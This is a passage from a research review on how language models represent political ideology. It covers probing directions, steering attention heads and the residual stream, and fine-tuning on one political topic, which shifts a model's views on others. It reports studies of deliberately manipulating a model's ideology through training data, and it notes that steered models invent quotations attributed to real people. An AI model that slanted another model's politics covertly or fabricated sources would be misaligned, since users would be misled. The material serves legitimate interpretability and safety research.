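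They then computed the direction v for each area in three ways. Lᵢ and Rᵢ are the activations on the left and right statements about headline i, and n is the number of headlines in the area.

*Difference of means.* Average each side and subtract:

v = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ − (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

*First principal component.* Take the difference within each pair, dᵢ = Lᵢ − Rᵢ, and find the direction of length 1 along which these differences vary most:

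v = the unit vector u that maximises Var(u·dᵢ)

*Logistic regression.* Fit weights w and a constant b so that the following formula predicts which side an activation h came from, with a penalty on large weights, and then scale w to length 1:

P(left | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),  v = w/‖w‖

The three methods can give quite different directions. The difference of means doesn't account for noise, which caused its error in the tweet-length example. Logistic regression corrects for noise, but it will use anything that separates the two sides, including their vocabulary. The principal component doesn't use the left and right labels to choose the line, so it may find some other way in which the pairs differ. It also misses any shift that is the same for every pair, because a constant has no variance. Researchers can avoid this by randomly swapping the order of subtraction within pairs.

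The accuracies reflect these differences. Hu and colleagues classified unseen statements as left or right, using the best layer for each area. Logistic regression averaged 92% to 96%, depending on the model, and the difference of means averaged 64% to 92%. The principal component reached 84% in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, but in four of the eight models it scored only 50% to 54%, where 50% is chance. We can therefore learn very little about politics from the angles between principal components in those four models.

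### How far the four directions overlap

Hu and colleagues counted the directions as disentangled if they correlated strongly within an area and weakly between areas, as measured by cosine similarity. They report that this pattern emerges in the later layers of the larger Llama model. They give numbers for only one pair of directions and show the rest as colours in a heatmap. For that pair, economic equality (left) and civil authority (right), the cosine similarity was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28 when the directions were computed with principal components.

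The 0.85 is hard to interpret. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so researchers have to use the labels to decide which end is left. This was unreliable in the early layers, where left and right texts barely differed. The AAAI conference version of Hu and colleagues' paper repeats the number, but the accompanying heatmap leaves out equality and shows only liberty, progress, authority and tradition.

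The strong correlations within each area may result from how the vectors are defined. By default, the paper defines the right-hand vector as the left-hand one reversed, so liberty and authority would have a cosine similarity of exactly −1 in any model, whatever it had learned about politics.

The equality and authority directions are mostly separate, but they may share a small left–right component. Their cosine similarity is −0.17, about ten times the typical magnitude for two random directions. If authority is the reverse of liberty, equality and liberty have a cosine similarity of +0.17, so the economic left and the civil left point slightly the same way.

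When Hu and colleagues plotted the activations at layer 20 in two dimensions, the right-leaning "market" texts overlapped with the left-leaning "liberty" texts. This makes political sense, since libertarians favour both free markets and personal freedom. A direction trained only to separate left from right would have to put these two similar groups on opposite sides.

But the two groups may also just use similar words. A sample market statement in the dataset criticises "excessive government intervention" and praises "economic freedom", while a sample liberty statement defends "individual choice". The keyword "regulation" appears in the lists for both equality and authority. So the wording of the prompts could have brought economic equality and civil authority closer together.

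### Stance, topic or wording

Each left-leaning statement has a right-leaning partner about the same headline, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the topic content they share but leaves the words typical of each side. Left-leaning economic statements use words about redistribution, while left-leaning diplomatic ones use words about asylum and open borders. The directions therefore include these differences in wording as well as the stance.

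A simple model shows how much they could matter. Let each issue direction be the sum of a shared stance component s and a wording component w that is specific to the issue, with all components perpendicular. The cosine similarity between two issue directions is then

|s|² / (|s|² + |w|²)

If the stance and wording components are equally long, the cosine similarity between the directions is 0.5. If the wording component is three times as long, the similarity is only 0.1. A wording component 2.2 times as long is enough to lower it to 0.17. Directions can therefore look almost separate even when the model represents the stance identically on every issue.

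Wording can also make the directions overlap when the stances have nothing in common. If GPT-4o writes in a warmer or more academic style whenever it plays the left-leaning assistant, all four directions will contain that style and so point partly the same way.

Hu and colleagues also tested their probes on texts based on the 8values questionnaire and on statements from a media-bias website. Their four sets of probes kept their accuracy better than a single left–right probe did, so the directions capture more than GPT-4o's phrasing of the training statements. In one version of the test, they ran each area's probe on statements from all four areas. To the extent that an economic probe can sort statements about religion or immigration, its direction must contain something that the areas share.

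A better design would use nearly the same words for both stances. Researchers could describe a bill and add either "I support this bill" or "I oppose this bill". If half of the bills were left-wing and half right-wing, neither "support" nor "oppose" would correlate with left or right.

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) adds centrist texts to the comparison. For both the economy and globalisation, left, centre and right texts fell roughly in that order along one dominant direction in versions of Llama and Qwen. This is good evidence that the models represent positions within an issue by degree, but it doesn't show whether the two issues share a direction.

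### The kind of speaker matters too

Angles between directions also depend on the persona the model is told to adopt. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, built 33 directions for everyday contrasts such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposing words. They rebuilt all 33 after telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, and again as a conservative Republican.

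Without a persona instruction, the liberal–conservative direction was close to perpendicular to the good–bad one. Under the liberal persona, "liberal" aligned with "good" (cosine similarity 0.39), and under the conservative persona, "conservative" did (0.47). The collective–individual direction aligned with good–bad under the liberal persona (0.29) but hardly at all under the conservative one. Seven other models changed in much the same way, and the correlation between two models' patterns of change averaged 0.84.

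These directions represent word meanings, not policy stances, but they show that a model's geometry need not be fixed. The directions for tax and abortion might be nearly perpendicular when a model acts as a neutral assistant and overlap strongly when it plays a partisan. Kim and colleagues' method can't detect this because it pools activations from prompts that name 552 different speakers.

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for where models encode different kinds of speaker, or personas. For each of 14 personas, they used at least 300 statements the persona would agree with and at least 300 it would not, all written by another model. Four personas were political (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ rights), five held ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and five had personality traits such as agreeableness.

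Cintas and colleagues found that in versions of Llama, Granite and Mistral, statements that matched a persona separated most clearly from the others in the last third of the layers. Kim and colleagues found their best heads mostly in the middle layers. These results are compatible because a probe can detect a property accurately as soon as it is present, while Cintas and colleagues measured how far apart the groups were. In Tam's experiment, the probe was already accurate by layer 14 of 32 and improved only slightly afterwards.

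Next they examined the 4,096 entries of Llama's last-layer activation. For each persona, they used a search procedure called Deep Scan to find the entries whose values on matching statements were most unusual compared with their values on non-matching ones.

| Type of persona | Entries shared by all personas of the type | Entries unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 386 (9.4%) | 84 to 227 |
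| Ethical | 719 (17.6%) | 15 to 57 |
| Personality | 312 (7.6%) | 62 to 209 |

Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views occupy more distinct regions than ethical ones. Yet among the political personas, conservatives and liberals overlapped the most. These two personas might share entries because they are opposite ends of one axis, or because both sets of statements are about politics in general.

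The specific personas were easier to tell apart than the general ones. When the procedure searched for one political persona among the other three, it was right about 97% of the statements it identified as anti-LGBTQ, compared with 74% for anti-immigration, 57% for liberal and 47% for conservative. This fits the idea that at least some issues have their own pattern in the activations.

But two directions can use the same entries and still be perpendicular. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are perpendicular, but they overlap completely by this measure because both use both entries. Two personas that share no entries do have perpendicular directions if all other entries are zero, but that is rarely true of real directions. We therefore can't use the table to determine how many political directions Llama has.

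### How to test for one axis or several

A more direct test compares many issue directions at once.

1. Fit a direction for each issue with the same method and at the same layer of the residual stream. Turn each one so that its positive end is on the right, and scale it to length 1.
2. Stack the directions as the rows of a table and find its principal components. Don't subtract the average row first, because the average is the shared left–right direction that the test is looking for.
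3. For each component, square its cosine similarity with every issue direction and add up the squares. With four issues, the totals for all components sum to 4. If all four directions are identical, the first component gets the whole 4. If they are all perpendicular, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.
4. Shuffle the left and right labels within each issue, refit the directions and repeat the calculation, perhaps a thousand times. Only totals larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones count as evidence of a shared axis.

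Suppose the four issues are tax, public spending, abortion and same-sex marriage. Here are two possible sets of cosine similarities:

| Cosine similarities | Totals for the four components |
|---|---|
| 0.33 between every pair of issues | 2.0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| 0.8 within the economic pair and within the social pair, 0.1 across | 2.0, 1.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

Both rows have the same average cosine similarity and the same first total, but the rest of their values are very different. In the first row, the issues share one left–right axis and each has a part of its own. The second row has two axes, one for the left–right component common to all four issues and one for the contrast between economic and social views. If 95% of shuffles gave a first total below 1.5 and a second total below 1.2, the test would find one shared axis in the first row and two in the second.

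The shuffles are necessary because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Directions fitted to shuffled labels tend to align with these high-variance directions, so they can overlap far more than random directions would. Kim and colleagues used shuffled labels for a similar purpose, but for one probe at a time.

The test can miss a second axis when the first is strong. If the similarities between the economic and social directions were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the totals would be 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second total would fall below the shuffled threshold of 1.2, even though the economic and social directions would still form two distinct groups. Researchers could then test whether the second component improves predictions, for example by fitting both components on tax and abortion and using them to predict spending and same-sex marriage.

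Noise causes the opposite error, making one axis look like several. A direction fitted on few texts is imprecise, which lowers its similarity to every other direction. To measure this effect, researchers can split each issue's texts in half and fit a direction to each half. If the two directions for each issue have a similarity of only 0.7, the usual correction for noise divides the similarity between issues by 0.7, which raises a similarity of 0.6 to about 0.86.

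Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues ran this test on a set of issue directions. Either row of the table would be consistent with issue directions that overlap only a little and a left–right probe that transfers from politicians to news outlets.

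## What moves when one political direction is steered

Steering experiments test how a model's writing changes when its activations are changed, which probes and angles between directions can't show. Almost all of these experiments use a general left–right direction. If steering makes a model more conservative on both abortion and immigration, the researchers intended both changes, so no untargeted attitude has moved. These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about how widely one direction affects a model's attitudes, but much less about whether shifting its attitude on one issue also shifts its attitude on another.

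### Where researchers push, and how hard

Kim and colleagues steer with the probes they fitted to lawmakers' voting scores. In each of the attention heads that predicted the scores best, they replace the output x with

x′ = x + α σ θ

where θ is the probe's list of weights, σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes left and a positive α pushes right. They apply the push in 16 to 96 heads at once, at every token the model writes.

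*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) also steers attention heads, usually 256 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering direction for each head is the difference between its mean activations on liberal and conservative texts. Tam instead steers the residual stream at layer 18 of the same model, and Hu and colleagues steer it at layers 15 to 25 of Mistral 7B.

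The steering strengths in these studies aren't comparable. Tam adds vectors 15% to 30% as long as the activation. Gurgurov and colleagues scale each direction to length 1 and measure σ, the standard deviation of activations along it, so their usual α of 25 moves a head's activation by 25 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. Kim and colleagues don't scale their direction θ to length 1, so the same α produces a shift of a different size in their study.

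Every method produces incoherent text if the steering is too strong. When Kim and colleagues raised α above 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent. This limit can be close to the strengths that work. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral to the economic right and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. At a strength of 2 it defended inheritance enthusiastically, and at 2.5 it produced strings of words like "agree agree".

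A layer where a probe detects ideology accurately may still be a poor place to steer. Gurgurov and colleagues' most accurate head, in layer 30 of 32, told liberal from conservative texts 90% of the time. But when Kim and colleagues steered only layers 22 to 32 of Llama-2, the slant of the essays was almost uncorrelated with steering strength (−0.022). For layers 1 to 21, the correlation was 0.540. Steering late leaves the model few layers in which to use the new information. Tam chose layer 18 as a compromise, because the partisan signal is stable by then and 14 layers remain.

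### One direction, many issues

Kim and colleagues had three models write short essays on nine issues, and began each essay for them with "I believe that". This produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, steering strength and number of steered attention heads. GPT-4o then rated the writer's ideology on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters (intraclass correlation 0.91).

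With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and political slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations suggests that steering strength accounted for about 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in slant. The rest came from differences between issues and from chance.

Steering moved the models' answers on all nine issues in the intended direction. Answers on immigration and abortion followed the steering most closely, and those on free speech and trust in science followed it least. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on the first two. Another possible reason is that the models' answers on trust in science were already lopsided, which would leave little room for change.

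None of the nine issues concerns taxes, wages or public spending, so the main experiment doesn't show whether the direction also affects the model's economic views. A smaller experiment offers some evidence. The researchers gave Llama-2 a neutral summary of the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, which took place after its training data ended, and asked for its opinion. When steered to the right, the model called the strike unnecessary. Across 21 essays, the correlation between steering strength and political slant was 0.470, but with so few essays the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.75.

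Gurgurov and colleagues gave their steered model the Political Compass test, which covers both economic and social issues. They presented each statement with 11 different wordings of the instruction. In English, steering moved the model toward the intended side of the compass with all 11 wordings. However, the researchers plot the positions without giving figures for each axis, so it is unclear how much of the movement was economic and how much was social.

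Directions built from English texts also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some of these languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. With α at 25, the average number of unusable answers to the test's 62 statements was:

| Language | Before steering | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
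| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered in the liberal direction in Turkish, the model gave no usable answer to more than half of the statements. Its position on the compass can then change just because answers are missing, even if none of the remaining ones has changed sides. The English and Slovenian results don't have this problem.

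Refusals affect the results in English too. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) steered two models using 1,000 two-option questions on topics from tax to abortion, with 874 to build the steering vectors and 126 to test them. Gemma 2 9B's probability of giving the liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, depending on the layer and the sign of the steering, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged only from 80% to 96%. Under stronger conservative steering, Gemma gave more conservative answers. Llama mostly gave more refusals, so counting only liberal answers would make it look as though it had moved right.

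Kabir and colleagues argue that Gemma is "ideologically deeper" than Llama. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that a test statement activated, on average, 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. This is weak evidence of political depth because the count included every active feature, political or not, and the two autoencoders came from different projects. Llama's autoencoder was also trained on the base model rather than the version the researchers steered.

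According to the paper's abstract, removing one core political feature from the deeper model changed its reasoning consistently across related topics, while the same operation in the shallower model produced refusals. But the paper doesn't identify the feature or the topics, and it reports no measurements of the change. The claim can't count as evidence that political topics share a feature until someone publishes these details.

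### The same direction on other tasks

If a model has a general left–right direction, steering along it should affect more than the essays the model writes. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used Kim and colleagues' method to steer Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three other tasks.

The first was detecting bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 policy statements in the name of 40 members of Congress, and the steered models classified each as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative when Zhang steered it left and most of them liberal when he steered it right. We would expect this if steering had moved what the model treats as the centre, since most positions look conservative from far on the left.

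Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite and called more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang concludes that this model treats its own leaning and the leaning of a text as the same thing. A simpler possibility is that steering made the word "liberal" more likely whatever the statement said. Asking the models to answer with neutral labels, such as 1 and 2, would help tell these explanations apart.

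The correlations in this experiment reach −0.99 in both Llama-2 and Qwen, but they don't measure the size of the effect. Zhang averaged the labels over all 240 statements at each of seven steering strengths, then correlated those averages with the strength. If the share of statements labelled liberal rose steadily from just 50% to 53%, the correlation would still be almost perfect.

Simulated voting responded much less predictably. Zhang asked the models whether a liberal voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative voter. For the liberal voter, all three models kept choosing Biden regardless of steering. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1's answers shifted in the expected direction, Qwen's barely changed, and Llama-2 chose Biden more often when steered to the right.

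Zhang takes this as a sign that models represent voting and political language in partly separate ways. But the task doesn't test this well. The prompt states the voter's ideology, so a model can answer correctly from general knowledge, whatever its own leaning. A political analyst who moved to the right would still expect liberals to vote for Biden. Steering also has little room to change the answer for the liberal voter, because that answer is close to certain without it. Llama-2's reversal is harder to explain this way, and it shows that a direction that reliably changes essays can have the opposite of the intended effect on another task.

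### Opinion or register

Steering may change a model's political position or only its style and vocabulary. Ratings of the writer's ideology combine the two.

When Kim and colleagues steered Llama-2's essays on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 US law that promotes nuclear power, the reasons changed but the essays still supported the act. When steered left, they supported it because it would help the climate and marginalised communities. When steered right, they supported it because the United States shouldn't depend on Russia and China for energy. Yet the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.479, almost identical to the 0.470 for the car workers' strike, where the steered essays did take different sides.

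Steering sometimes adds new material without removing the old. When steered to the right on same-sex marriage, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, but then added that marriage should be defined as between a man and a woman.

Tam fitted her direction to tweets by members of Congress, so it contains whatever separates Republican from Democratic tweets, including tone and favourite sources. It should therefore be especially sensitive to register. She steered Llama 3.1 8B on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues, and in some of the examples she published, the model's position reversed. It wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable and effective when steered left, and that it would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

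In other examples, only the voice changed. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, but the leftward version quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward version cited medical associations. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, the leftward version had Barack Obama warning against it and the rightward version argued that it would be constitutional. Tam doesn't count how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell from the examples whether position or voice changed more often. Tam also gives no unsteered completions for comparison, and a model that samples its words can finish the same sentence in very different ways without steering.

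In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used 84 prompts to compare readings along this direction in the same model and in the base version Meta trained it from. The readings ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the trained one. Tam warns against treating the base readings as a measure of partisanship, because the direction came from the trained model.

The prompts at the two extremes suggest that readings depend heavily on the voice the model writes in. The base model's highest reading came from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and its lowest from one about the American Civil Liberties Union. In both cases the base model continued in the organisation's own voice, while the trained model described the organisation from outside. The trained model's readings fell almost entirely on the Republican side even though its answers were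 balanced, so a reading on this direction doesn't predict which position the model will take.

Tam then examined the five political features she had found with her sparse autoencoder. On the 84 prompts, they were occasionally active in the base model and never active in the trained one. Yet steering the trained model along the whole partisan direction does change its text. The steering might work mainly through features for voice and style, or it might reactivate the policy features. Tam also steered individual features, and concludes that training has cut the link between the model's partisan structure and what it writes. This conclusion fits the first explanation better. Running the autoencoder on the steered activations would test it directly by showing which features the steering activates.

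Steering can shift a model's register even when the model is told to write neutrally. Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 policy statements in politically neutral language and had GPT-5 judge the results. Steering left produced more left-leaning rewrites, and steering right produced more right-leaning ones. In one case, the model steered left added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a sentence about privacy and safety in schools.

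Kabir and colleagues provide the best evidence that steering changes positions as well as style, because their model had to choose between two given options, which left no room for style. Steering lowered Gemma's probability of choosing the liberal answer to less than half. The new position may not be firmly held, though, because the steered Gemma's answers became less consistent when the researchers added arguments to the prompts.

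An experiment could measure how steering affects both position and register in the same model. Researchers could measure the model's position by asking it to support or oppose a series of bills in one word. They could then have it write essays arguing for an assigned position and ask readers to rate only the style. If steering changed the style of the essays but not the one-word answers, it would have changed only the register.

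### Effects that cross the boundary of politics

Steering a model along a political direction also changes things that aren't political, such as essay length. On gun control and climate change, the models that Kim and colleagues steered wrote much longer essays when pushed left than when pushed right. Length is worth controlling for because a longer essay has more room for arguments that a rater can recognise as liberal.

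Tam's steered model often invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually from the side it was steered toward. In one, a Republican congressman predicted that Medicare for All would bring a huge tax increase. The choice of speaker suggests that the direction carries information about who belongs to which side. But the fabrication itself may have another cause, because the model still invented a newspaper byline, with a date and time, when Tam removed the partisan component instead of adding to it. Her prompts were unfinished sentences that resemble the start of a news story, and that alone may prompt the model to supply a source.

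Tam also tried five prompts with no explicit political content. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left. If steered right, it suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and emphasised low costs. Its answers about the meaning of the American Dream also differed greatly, but its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. Tam concludes that the direction matters where partisanship has influenced how people write about a subject. Five prompts are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the same steering affects some topics and not others.

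Steering a non-political behavior can also shift a model's political answers. *SteeringSafety* (2025), an evaluation of steering's side effects, reports that steering against hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, moved Gemma left and Llama right. These opposite shifts are evidence against any simple rule that more accurate answers lean to one side. Researchers fit steering vectors separately for each model, so a vector can pick up a political component in one model that is absent or reversed in another. A developer who steers a model for accuracy would have to test that model's political answers afterwards, because they could shift in the opposite direction from another model's.

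Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to steer personality traits separately by first removing the overlap between the traits' directions. They made the directions perpendicular, but the traits still moved together.

The two-number example from earlier shows how this can happen. The tax vector was (1, 0) and the abortion vector (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the overlap from the tax vector and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the abortion vector:

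0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

But suppose that later layers read abortion attitudes with the probe (0, 1.25). The original tax vector had no effect on this reading, but the corrected one lowers it by 0.75 for each unit of steering, so the correction creates a side effect. To avoid this, researchers need to make the tax vector perpendicular to the direction the model uses to *read* abortion attitudes. Even that works only if the later layers respond roughly linearly.

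### The missing issue-by-issue test

None of these political steering experiments includes a table showing how steering on each issue affects answers on all the others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) has such a table for fine-tuning, with a row for each topic and leaning used in training, and columns for the shares of left, neutral and right answers on six topics.

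Hu and colleagues came closest to testing for entanglement by steering, because they fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social views. But their published examples steer along the economic direction and ask economic questions, so they don't show whether economic steering changes answers on abortion or immigration, or whether civil steering changes answers on tax. The researchers also note that models were harder to steer on some economic topics, such as healthcare.

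One of their tests also shows that a model's final answer can hide an internal change. They asked the model about raising taxes on the rich to help the poor, and translated the activations at each layer into the words the model was closest to producing. Under a rightward push, the top word was "negative" until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it. "Subject" can begin a reply that the question is subjective and the model can't answer. A table of only final answers would show no movement here, although the push had changed the model's internal tendency.

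Filling in the table would take four steps.

1. Fit a direction for each issue on texts that don't mention the others, with the same method and at the same layer.
2. Adjust the strength of each push until it changes answers on its own issue by the same amount, for example by 1 in log-odds. Otherwise a direction could appear to cause more spillover only because the researchers pushed harder.
3. Measure the change on every other issue, on non-political questions, and in refusals and length. Ask for both short answers and free text.
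4. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with a general left–right direction.

The result might look like this, with invented numbers for the change in log-odds toward the right:

| Direction pushed | Tax answers | Abortion answers | Non-political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Abortion | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In this case, steering the model's attitude on tax changes its attitude on abortion much more than the reverse. Cosine similarity between the two directions can't show this difference because it is symmetric. Steering along a single left–right direction can't show it either, because that moves both issues at once.

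Each cell of the table would need many answers. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of right-leaning answers requires about 390 independent answers with steering and 390 without it. Kim and colleagues had 1,134 essays, or 126 per issue, divided among three models and seven steering strengths. That is enough to show a general trend but too few to measure a small side effect on one issue in one model.

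Steering a model on tax might shift its abortion answers by making it write as a typical American conservative, who also opposes abortion. To test this, researchers could repeat the steering while telling the model to write as a libertarian who supports legal abortion. If the tax answers still changed but the abortion answers did not, the spillover would have depended on the speaker the model was imitating. If both changed, the two issues would be connected more directly.

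## What moves when a model is fine-tuned on one topic

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Kai Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on one political topic at a time and tabulated the effects.

Such a table can show two effects. In *coherent spillover*, the untargeted attitudes move in the same political direction as the training data. In *general disturbance*, they change in much the same way whether the data lean left or right, because training has altered how the model answers questions in general. Most published experiments show some of both.

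### Six topics, trained one at a time

Chen and colleagues built the IdeoINST dataset. Starting from Pew Research survey questions, GPT-4 wrote about 1,000 new questions on each of six topics. It then answered every question twice, once from the left and once from the right, in under 100 words and without naming a political side. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic, after removing any training question that GPT-3.5 classified as relevant to the other five topics.

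GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right. A model's score on a topic is its share of right answers minus its share of left ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The published shares give these shifts in Llama-2's scores after right-leaning training:

| Trained on | Crime and guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
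| Economy | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Immigration | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Science | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

Fine-tuning a model on one topic also causes large shifts on other topics, sometimes larger than the shift on the trained topic. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on right-leaning science answers moved it by 1.15 on the economy but by only 0.34 on science. The science shift was smaller partly because GPT-4, the grader, rated 64% of the dataset's own right-leaning science answers as neutral. Even a model that copied those answers perfectly would not score far to the right.

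The columns differ mainly because the model started with different scores on different topics. Before training, Llama-2 scored between −0.66 and −0.83 on the economy, gender and race, and close to zero on the other three topics, so it had more room to move right on the first three. Left-leaning training shows the reverse pattern. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved the immigration score by −0.78 and the race score by only −0.13, because the answers on race were already nearly all left-leaning. A big number in the table is therefore weak evidence that two topics are closely linked.

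The effect of immigration training on guns is the odd one out. Right-leaning immigration answers moved Llama-2's answers on guns 0.20 to the *left*, and left-leaning immigration answers moved them 0.51 to the left. If R and L are the shifts after right-leaning and left-leaning training, we can split them into two parts:

shared shift = (R + L)/2  partisan shift = (R − L)/2

Here the shared shift is −0.35 and the partisan shift is 0.16, so most of the movement didn't depend on which side the data took. In GPT-3.5, the same two datasets moved answers on guns by 0.75 and −0.71. That makes the shared shift 0.02 and the partisan shift 0.73, so the spillover was almost entirely coherent. This split is reliable only when a model starts near the middle of the scale, as both models did on guns. A model that starts near one end can move much further in one direction than in the other, which alone produces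 a shared shift.

The prompt may have contributed to the shared shift in Llama-2, because it asked for an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology". Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 mostly followed this instruction, and only 2% of its answers on guns were neutral. After the right-leaning immigration training, 21% were. Training may therefore have changed how closely the model followed the instruction as well as which side it took. Llama-2 also moved left when Chen and colleagues trained it only on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers. They suspect that Alpaca has some political content, but a general disturbance from fine-tuning could also explain the shift.

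They also considered whether the trained models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 rates as partisan. They gave the models Political Compass questions and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, grade the answers. Every trained model moved in the expected direction. For right-leaning training, the shifts were 0.63 to 0.89 in GPT-3.5 but only 0.03 to 0.34 in Llama-2. This rules out a quirk of GPT-4 as the explanation, though Claude could well rate the same phrases as partisan.

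The topics are also less separate than they appear, because the filter checked only the questions. One right-leaning answer about racial inequality in the dataset stresses individual responsibility and merit, and it would fit a debate about welfare just as well.

A small amount of fine-tuning data on one topic can shift a model's answers on others. After Llama-2 was trained on 100 right-leaning answers about gender, its answers on the economy and race moved clearly to the right, although those on immigration hardly changed. A thousand answers still had a substantial effect when mixed with some 50 times as many Alpaca examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reused the IdeoINST dataset, with a similar grading method, on four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and again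 found spillover between topics. This shows that the effect isn't limited to older models, but any flaw in the dataset or grading method would affect both studies.

### Two hundred economics answers

IdeoINST is openly partisan. Graham and colleagues tested whether training material a company might plausibly use would have the same effect. They produced left-leaning and balanced answers to their 200 economics questions, in addition to the right-leaning ones. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, the left-leaning answer stresses how concentrated wealth is, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

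On the judge model's scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the shift for a question p and a political category k is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. Averaging Δₖ(p) over all the questions in a category gives the category's shift. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

| Category | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
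|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
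| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Graham and colleagues report that the untargeted categories shifted by an average of −0.19 after right-leaning training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. (The table comes from a repeat of the evaluation, in which the averages were slightly larger, −0.20 and +0.19.) On economics questions that the models had not seen in training, the shifts were −0.23 and +0.26. The average untargeted category therefore moved about four-fifths as far as economics after right-leaning training, and about two-thirds as far after left-leaning training. The right-trained model moved further on criminal justice than on economics.

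Training on the two datasets moved every category in opposite directions by similar amounts, so nearly all of this movement is partisan shift. The confidence intervals exclude zero in all ten categories for both models, but they only reflect variation between questions. The researchers trained one model per dataset, so we don't know how much the numbers would change if they trained again on the same answers.

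The shift also reached eight everyday categories, including holiday planning and food. Graham and colleagues found almost no shift on their 46 non-political control questions, and they take this as evidence that the shift is not a generic side effect of fine-tuning. This control is weaker than it seems because the judge scored those answers only for political lean. A model could reverse its opinion of every hobby on the list and still score about 0.5.

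In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on food-safety answers, then scored its responses to the same 46 questions on a scale from rigorously scientific (0) to credulous (1). Training on accurate answers lowered the score by 0.27, and training on pseudoscience raised it by 0.59, so the control questions are neutral only with respect to politics. They do show that the judge doesn't mistake a dry academic style for conservatism when there is no political content to grade.

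### Music, finance and workplace advice

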